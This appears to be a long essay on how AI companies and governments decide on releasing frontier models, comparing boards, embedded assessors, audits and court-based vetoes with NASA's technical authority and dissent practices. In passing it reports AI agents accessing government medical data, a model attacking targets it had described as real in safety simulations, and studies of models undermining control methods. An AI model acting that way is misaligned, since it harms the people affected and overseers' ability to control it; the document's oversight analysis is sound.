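When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, they said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Helen Toner, one of those directors, said on a podcast six months later that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman once told the directors that a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for proof, she found that it had approved only one.

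Altman was back within days, and what happened is still disputed. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. The case also doesn't fit the model neatly, because nobody has shown that Altman withheld information for fear that the board would interfere. Toner's reported request for a document about the three additions is still instructive, because she didn't need to understand GPT-4 to make it.

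Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent of management than OpenAI's directors are. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint four of the company's seven directors. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also hadn't seen anything in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly required the company to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The trustees don't have to rely only on management for information, though, because they can request an outside review of a Risk Report.

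### Assessors who work inside the company

Outside evaluators used to get a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and testing the model can't reveal that. Apollo says no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident.

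Evaluators also had little protection if a company disliked their conclusions. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reported that it hadn't changed any conclusions at OpenAI's request. But it added that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

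Anthropic and OpenAI have since brought in *embedded assessors*, outside evaluators who work inside the company with more access than the public has. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October 2026, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November.

| | METR at Anthropic | Embedded assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who are they? | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
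| What can they see? | Much of what an employee can | What they need for an agreed piece of work |
| Can they stop a release? | No such power announced | No such power announced |
| Who controls publication? | METR, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | The assessors, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

The difference in access matters most for problems that nobody expected. Transluce, which studies how AI systems behave, has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Apollo has six people and four months to find out whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). A team with a narrow task may answer these questions better than one with broad access. But if the worst problem at OpenAI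 this winter falls outside every agreement, the assessors may not find it. An evaluator with an employee's access has a better chance of coming across it.

On September 12, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get employee-like access. AI safety researchers told NPR that the November program fell far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), though he likes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. OpenAI calls the program a first phase. Apollo's agreement lets it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which should help outsiders judge the program. If OpenAI refuses to show Apollo something important, readers may at least learn that there is a gap.

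Embedded assessors are closer to specialists than to later reviewers because they examine the models themselves. They are most useful as a second source for people who have a veto. The SSC, for example, could use Transluce's findings to check what management says about the alignment tests. But a six-week project may not finish before the next release, and an assessor who finds something alarming can only report it, not veto the release.

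### The cost of getting inside

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work full time inside large banks. The comparison somewhat overstates METR's power, because bank examiners represent a government that can order a bank to change what it does. After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York branch of the Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review how it had supervised banks. He found that some examiners had still become too deferential, partly because they thought a friendly approach would get them more information.

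METR could come under the same pressure. Nobody has claimed that it has softened a conclusion, and its November criticism of Anthropic's report is some evidence that it hasn't. But an evaluator whose access depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to avoid offending the company, and that reason gets stronger as the access improves.

Assessors also need employees who will talk to them. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, Tomek Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to the SSC and the SAG. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three say they acted within the company's norms at the time. They warned that their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outsiders, and asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may do so.

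The letter gives one side of a dispute. It raised the fear that OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to end its work with METR, but METR was among the four organizations that signed in November. Whoever was right about the dismissals, frightened staff are still a concern, because an assessor can read every transcript and still not hear from the engineer who knows which test was broken.

### Auditors by the end of the year

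The largest companies will soon have auditors too. On September 29, 2026, they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments agreed with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

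OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of meeting its commitments under the Accord, a claim Mowshowitz finds plausible. But assessments and audits can check different things. An assessor might ask whether Kestrel is dangerous, while an auditor might only check that the company ran the tests it promised and sent the results to the right committee. Illinois has passed a law requiring this kind of audit. From January 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

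A compliance audit could catch a chief executive who skipped the SAG, but not one who heard its objection and released the model anyway. However, checking compliance takes much less technical knowledge than judging a model, so auditors can do it well without working inside the company.

Outside evaluators can also keep some information hidden from the company. MINT Research describes a pilot in which, according to researchers at Google DeepMind, Google couldn't see the evaluator's test prompts. Hiding the prompts stops a developer from preparing its model for the test. The researchers expect this protection to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for evaluations by governments, which have their own secrets.

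### Should a government be able to say no?

*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) praises OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra but objects to OpenAI being the one to make it. A company makes money from having the best model on the market, and some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic. Even if OpenAI keeps making careful decisions, its competitors may not. Jackson also writes that OpenAI seemingly took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

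That last point supports the case for a government veto, but it also shows why officials might use one badly, since they can't weigh evidence that a company hasn't given them.

In the United States, officials currently see some models before release but can't block them. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that under a June executive order, developers may give agencies access for up to 30 days before a broad release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the process covers, using classified tests. The order expressly doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or approval. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that the White House doesn't plan to publish the framework for these reviews.

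Officials reviewed GPT-6 Astra this way. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that they hadn't reported anything OpenAI needed to change. The Next Web considers this weaker than it sounds, because the release didn't need government approval. It's still some evidence, since an official who found something alarming could have said so. But outsiders can't judge how strong that evidence is without knowing what the officials tested or for how long.

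Companies may cooperate partly because officials have no veto. As with the strict board, a developer risks little by being open with officials who can only comment. If they could stop a launch worth billions, the developer's lawyers would probably want to approve every document first. A government that wants a veto therefore also needs the power to demand evidence and a penalty for hiding it.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate a model if the developer's documentation is inadequate or if the Commission's scientific panel raises an alert, and it can demand access to the model or its source code. These powers apply to models already on the market, so the Commission can't use them to prevent harm on the day of release.

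Officials with a veto don't have to know less than the companies or act slowly, though these are the usual objections to a government veto. Governments can employ their own specialists, as the FDA does for drugs and Britain's AI Security Institute does for AI. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, said that in the institute's simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked even targets that it had described as real, a finding that would interest anyone deciding on a release. The institute published its report on September 28, more than three weeks after the launch, although OpenAI may have heard the results earlier.

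A review also needn't add much delay if it runs alongside the company's own work. OpenAI spent most of August strengthening Astra's safeguards, and a 30-day government review could have run during much of that time.

The shortage of qualified people is a more serious problem. When Christiano joined OpenAI's foundation, he kept his government job as an adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but he will take no part in the Center's work involving OpenAI or in its evaluation of any model. This is the right way to handle the conflict of interest, though it also means the government's evaluators lost his expertise when OpenAI's board gained it.

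Employing experts doesn't guarantee that the person in charge listens to them, as the FDA's reviewers have found. An AI agency's approval chain would have the same weaknesses.

### What a court would have to believe

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model, but only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates criticized it as weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

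Going to court has some advantages because the government has to state its reasons, the company can answer them, and an official can't block a model out of spite or to please a competitor. The judge would know less about AI than anyone else in the approval chain, but would hear specialists from both sides question each other's evidence, which few chief executives do.

A government that blocks a model could lose in court if the judge demands too much proof. If a wrongful release would do 1,000 times as much harm as a wrongful block, it makes sense to block any model with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing that harm. A judge who required the government to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not would in effect be treating the two mistakes as equally bad. An official who believed there was a 5% chance of disaster would lose the case despite having an overwhelming reason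 to block the model.

A judge could read the standard differently and accept that a 5% chance of catastrophe is itself a catastrophic risk. Dangers that build up over months, or that appear only after criminals have had time to experiment, might still not count as "imminent". The testers who found GPT-4o slightly off, and the engineers who worried about Challenger's O-rings, couldn't have met a demanding version of the standard, because they had no number to offer.

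A high standard of evidence suits a government with little information much better than a well-informed one, because it prevents officials from blocking models on a hunch. If an agency had its own testers inside the companies and a record of being right, Congress could reasonably let it stop a release for a few weeks on weaker evidence and require it to go to court only for a longer ban.

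## Which rules keep a veto from discarding what specialists know?

The most useful rules get the specialists' evidence to the person deciding and make that person predict what will happen next. A ban on releasing models over specialists' objections protects people more, but it blocks so many safe models that a company should probably use it only for harms it can't undo. NASA has tried versions of most of these rules since it lost the shuttle Columbia, with mixed results.

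### Letting reviewers stop a release but not force one

Under this rule, the chief executive of the company that built Kestrel, a hypothetical model, could block its release after the testers cleared it but couldn't release it while they objected.

The Columbia accident investigators recommended an engineering authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA now has *technical authorities* for engineering, safety and health below its top level. Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner explain in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (2023) that these officials get their power from NASA's administrator, through a chain parallel to the project managers'. The engineering and safety chains also have independent funding. According to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, a technical authority's ruling on one of its own requirements binds the program manager, though the manager can ask for a review higher up.

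Engineers with this authority are supposed to give the engineering community's position, even if it differs from their own. An AI company would need a similar rule requiring a single authority to weigh every testing team's objections before blocking a release.

Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005), in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, simulated NASA's original design for an independent technical authority 200 times, varying its settings by up to 30%. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time. In the others, it gained influence quickly and then lost it. Accidents became frequent, and the overwhelmed safety staff granted waivers to keep the shuttle flying. Even in the successful runs, the authority weakened as people came to see safety as a solved problem.

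Those proportions depend on the modelers' assumptions, and NASA later changed the design. Still, one useful warning sign from the model is that the best engineers no longer want the job, which an AI company could easily check.

Dulac and colleagues also warn that an authority loses support if it blocks safe decisions or takes too long. A stop-only rule makes both more likely. In the earlier worked example, the later reviewer's veto prevented 12 wrongful releases but added 243 wrongful blocks, so it was worthwhile only if a wrongful release was at least about 20 times as bad as an indefinite block. Making the stop temporary would lower that threshold. If a two-week hold did a tenth as much harm as an indefinite block, and the extra testing caught half of those 12 unsafe models, the threshold would fall to about 4 times.

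Research on *high-reliability organizations*, which do dangerous work with few accidents, also supports making it easy to call a stop. In 1987 Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described US aircraft carriers where even the most junior sailor on deck could halt flight operations without asking a superior, and wouldn't get into trouble for a false alarm. Later research in the same tradition found that in a crisis, decisions tend to move to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank.

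But halting a landing on an aircraft carrier delays it by only minutes, and the crew sees enough landings to learn whose alarms to trust. An AI company deciding whether to halt a release has neither advantage. The researchers also chose organizations with good records, so it's hard to tell which habits produced those records. NASA told the Columbia investigators that any employee could stop work at the first sign of trouble, but they found that the agency didn't really work that way.

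Giving specialists a veto also gives everyone who wants the release a reason to pressure them, as NASA's managers pressured the contractor before Challenger. A company could make this harder by recording the specialists' position before the meeting and letting them withdraw an objection only if they name the evidence that changed their minds.

### Requiring written reasons

In June 2006 about 20 senior NASA officials voted on whether the shuttle Discovery was ready to launch, and two said no (Kestenbaum, 2006). Those two, chief engineer Chris Scolese and head of safety Bryan O'Connor, worried that foam might break off 37 "ice-frost ramps" on the fuel tank and hit the shuttle. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway.

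Both men wrote by hand on the flight certificate that they were "no-go" but didn't object to the flight, because they saw no direct threat to the crew. *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) reports that Griffin attended the review and explained his reasoning publicly. He thought the engineers had rated the danger too high, and that even if foam hit the shuttle, the crew could reach the space station and wait there for rescue. He accepted some risk of losing the vehicle because NASA had to finish building the station before the shuttle retired in 2010.

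These reasons were specific enough for others to check. One weak point was that the rescue shuttle would have had the same ramps, and O'Connor conceded that deciding to launch it would be difficult. Discovery's safe return that July is weak evidence about who was right, since even the people who voted no expected most such flights to go well.

Written reasons can become routine. SpaceRef reports that at a later readiness review, the same two officials again voted no-go over the ramps and again didn't object to flying. Repeating their vote may have been reasonable if the evidence hadn't changed. But if everyone expects the safety chief to vote no and the shuttle to fly, people learn little from the vote.

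A chief executive should also draft the reasons for a decision before announcing it, and the specialists should be able to reply that the draft doesn't answer their main finding. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on accountability in 1999 and found that having to explain a decision makes people think more carefully mainly when they know beforehand that they will have to explain it and don't know what their audience wants to hear. People who have already committed themselves tend to defend their choice instead.

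### Putting the specialists in the room

At NASA's readiness reviews, the technical authorities meet with the person making the decision, and the officials in charge poll everyone at the end (TIME). This practice faced a hard test after several thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule in June 2024 as it took two astronauts to the space station. After a summer of debate, NASA's representatives decided unanimously to bring the capsule back without the astronauts.

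At the time, this looked like a success for the reforms. Kent Rominger, a member of NASA's outside safety panel, said that the culture appeared healthy and that people with differing opinions were "being listened to", SpaceNews reported.

Investigators who conducted 66 interviews took a much less favorable view. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), staff described yelling in meetings and said they didn't have enough time to evaluate the data. Some felt they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Others saw the optimistic presentations from Boeing and NASA's program staff as lobbying, which discouraged dissent. The meetings had no published agenda, so people felt they had to attend every one in case it decided how the crew would return.

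In *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, Roberto (2026) sees many of the problems he and his colleagues found when they studied Columbia.

The decision to bring Starliner back empty still looks right. The capsule landed safely, but a thruster failure on the way down left it one more failure away from a loss that would have killed a crew. NASA made its worse decision earlier, when it accepted a known, unresolved thruster risk and launched the astronauts. Aerospace America reports that NASA's wish to have two companies flying crews sometimes overrode technical concerns. The astronauts could come home on a SpaceX capsule instead, which probably also helped the cautious side that summer.

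Meeting the specialists is also much less useful after the decision has been made. In January 2026 NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, invited critics of the heat shield on Artemis II, a crewed flight around the Moon, to headquarters. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut, wrote in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* that Isaacman began by declaring the decision final and that NASA didn't let Camarda present his case. Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions* gives a more favorable account, in which Isaacman had reviewed the data and wanted the critics to be able to question NASA's experts. The blogger, who had opposed the flight, was partly reassured. The meeting may have helped people understand the decision, but it came too late to change it.

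### Fixing thresholds before the results

If a company chooses its threshold after seeing a model's score, it can choose one that the model passes. Some evidence from medicine suggests that committing in advance changes what people report. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published after 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Other things about the trials also changed, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

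Besides setting the threshold, a company has to decide before testing how to treat close scores and how to count abandoned tasks. Kestrel scored 58% against a threshold of 60%, but with 400 tasks the margin of error is about five points either way. The company should already have decided whether a score that close counts as reaching the threshold. If it had also decided to count each unexplained abandonment as half a pass, Kestrel would have scored 63%, and nobody would have had to argue about the testers' hunch.

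Fixed thresholds can go out of date. NASA had classified the ice-frost ramps as "probable/catastrophic", which made them an unacceptable risk. That rating covered about 100 flights, but the shuttle had only about 17 left. If "probable" meant even odds over 100 flights, the chance of a catastrophe over 17 was about 11%, which is still high but lower than the rating implied. Because of the rating, the decision did at least go up to Griffin.

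AI thresholds probably go out of date quickly, because better tools can make an old model more capable and a leaked test can make a new one look more capable than it is. A company could give each threshold an expiry date. A looser threshold proposed after the results are in should apply only to the next model. A stricter one could apply immediately, since new evidence sometimes shows that the old threshold was too lax.

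### Giving dissenters a route past their managers

NASA's *formal dissent* process lets anyone, at any level, challenge a decision. The two sides agree on what the dispute is, each sets out the risks it sees, and then someone decides. If the dissenter still disagrees, they can appeal, up to the administrator. A technical authority guides them through the process, and NASA forbids retaliation. OpenAI and Anthropic have no similar process for a tester who only thinks the chief executive weighed the evidence badly.

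It is hard to show that formal dissent channels work. POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, a review of these channels at US agencies, found few public cases in which using one led to a change. Public cases may understate the channels' effect, because a manager who expects a formal dissent might quietly fix the problem first. But Hyde and colleagues describe a common situation at NASA in which people keep fighting a decision and nobody files a dissent. Fifteen years after the Columbia accident, NASA (2018) was still planning to tell its staff how to escalate a dissent.

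NASA's dissent process also starts late. During the Starliner debate, officials said nobody could dissent because there was no decision yet (The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?*, 2024). An AI company should let testers challenge schedules and test plans as well as release decisions.

Promises of protection may not convince people either. In July 2025, 287 current and former NASA employees signed a letter of "formal dissent" against budget cuts and changes to technical authority, 156 of them anonymously, according to Jalopnik's *NASA Employees Know They Can Only Save Themselves From A Trump-Forced Turndown*. More than half evidently didn't trust the official protection, though criticizing White House policies may feel more dangerous than raising an engineering concern.

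The dissenter also needs to be able to appeal to someone with authority. NASA's safety panel says technical authority requires consistent standards, enough resources, lasting support from leaders, and independence from cost and schedule pressure. The panel warned in its 2025 report that staff losses and uncertain budgets threaten NASA's oversight (Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*, 2026).

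### Kestrel's release meeting, rewritten

In the original story, Kestrel's chief executive reads a one-page summary and releases the model as though it were under the threshold. Suppose the company now requires the lead tester to attend, lets the chief executive open any transcript, and demands written reasons and forecasts for any override.

The evening before the meeting, the chief executive opens 10 of the 168 failed runs at random. A sample of that size has a 94% chance of including at least one abandoned task, and this one includes two. The next morning, the chief executive asks the lead tester about them. The tester explains that there are 38 more and that the true score is probably about 63%. The tester wants two more weeks to find out what someone with a stolen laboratory login could do.

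The chief executive accepts that Kestrel has reached the threshold, so the company must have the required safeguards. But the chief executive doesn't want to wait two weeks, and writes that only fifty vetted laboratories will have access and the company can cut any of them off within an hour. The tester replies that this deals with beginners who sign up but not with stolen logins. The chief executive agrees to require a physical security key for every login, then approves the release over the tester's remaining objection.

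The company still overrules its tester, but now they disagree about stolen logins rather than whether Kestrel is dangerous at all. If the sales team later wants to offer the model to everyone, it will find a written record that the release depended on having only fifty customers.

Following these rules takes an evening and a longer meeting. They wouldn't stop a chief executive who was determined to launch and good at writing justifications, so the company also asks for forecasts.

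### Scoring overrides when serious harm is rare

A company can't wait for catastrophes to find out whose judgment is better. It can ask both sides to forecast smaller events that would show whether the danger was real, such as near misses and rollbacks. A rollback is a withdrawal like OpenAI's of the GPT-4o update. For Kestrel, the forecasts might look like this:

| Event within 90 days | Chief executive | Testers | Did it happen? |
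|---|---|---|---|
| Someone outside the fifty laboratories gets access | 5% | 30% | No |
| An outside red team gets past the filter | 10% | 40% | Yes |
| The company restricts or withdraws access | 10% | 40% | Yes |
| Kestrel scores over 65% with better tools | 20% | 50% | No |

The *Brier score* is a standard way to score these forecasts. It is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Here the chief executive scores 0.42 and the testers 0.27.

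The testers did better, but somebody who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. One release also isn't enough to judge anyone, especially when its events aren't independent. The company probably restricted access because the filter failed.

Forecasts accumulate much faster than disasters, though. If the chief executive keeps saying 10% and the testers keep saying 40%, and one of them is right, it takes about 7 to 10 independent forecasts on average for the results to favor the better forecaster by ten to one. The earlier comparison of disaster estimates took roughly 250 releases to reach the same ratio. But someone who predicts filter failures well may not be good at predicting whether a failure would lead to mass deaths.

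A company can learn more from measurements than from just knowing whether anything went wrong. After Artemis II returned in April 2026, NASA (2026) found that its heat shield had lost little charred material, consistent with ground tests done after the heat shield was damaged on the previous flight. This finding supports NASA's explanation of the earlier damage better than the crew's survival alone does, because a crew can also survive with a bad heat shield by luck.

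Someone other than the decision-maker should judge how the decision turned out. NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which oversees Starliner, at first investigated itself. It didn't declare a mishap, partly out of concern for its reputation, even though the costs were a hundred times the threshold for the most serious kind (NASASpaceflight, 2026). NASA declared one in February 2026, and its safety panel now wants the agency to declare mishaps and close calls promptly (NASA). An AI company could define a near miss before the release and have its board's staff or an embedded assessor decide whether one occurred.

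Someone also has to keep the list of overrides. NASA tells each of its centers to record every formal dissent, its status and how far up it went. An AI company should also record specialists' first positions, because managers could otherwise keep an override off the list by persuading specialists to withdraw their objections. A count of overrides may give little warning of rising risk. In the simulation by Dulac and colleagues, waivers accumulated only once risk was already rising fast, while the number of problems under investigation gave an earlier signal. An AI company's equivalent might be the number of test findings nobody has had time to look into.

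People who veto a release should make forecasts too. A chief executive who blocks a cleared model for three weeks could write down the chance that the extra testing will find something serious enough to change the decision. If the chief executive says 50% each time and the testing finds nothing in ten such holds, the company has good reason to think the chief executive is too quick to block. It would still have to check that someone actually did the testing.
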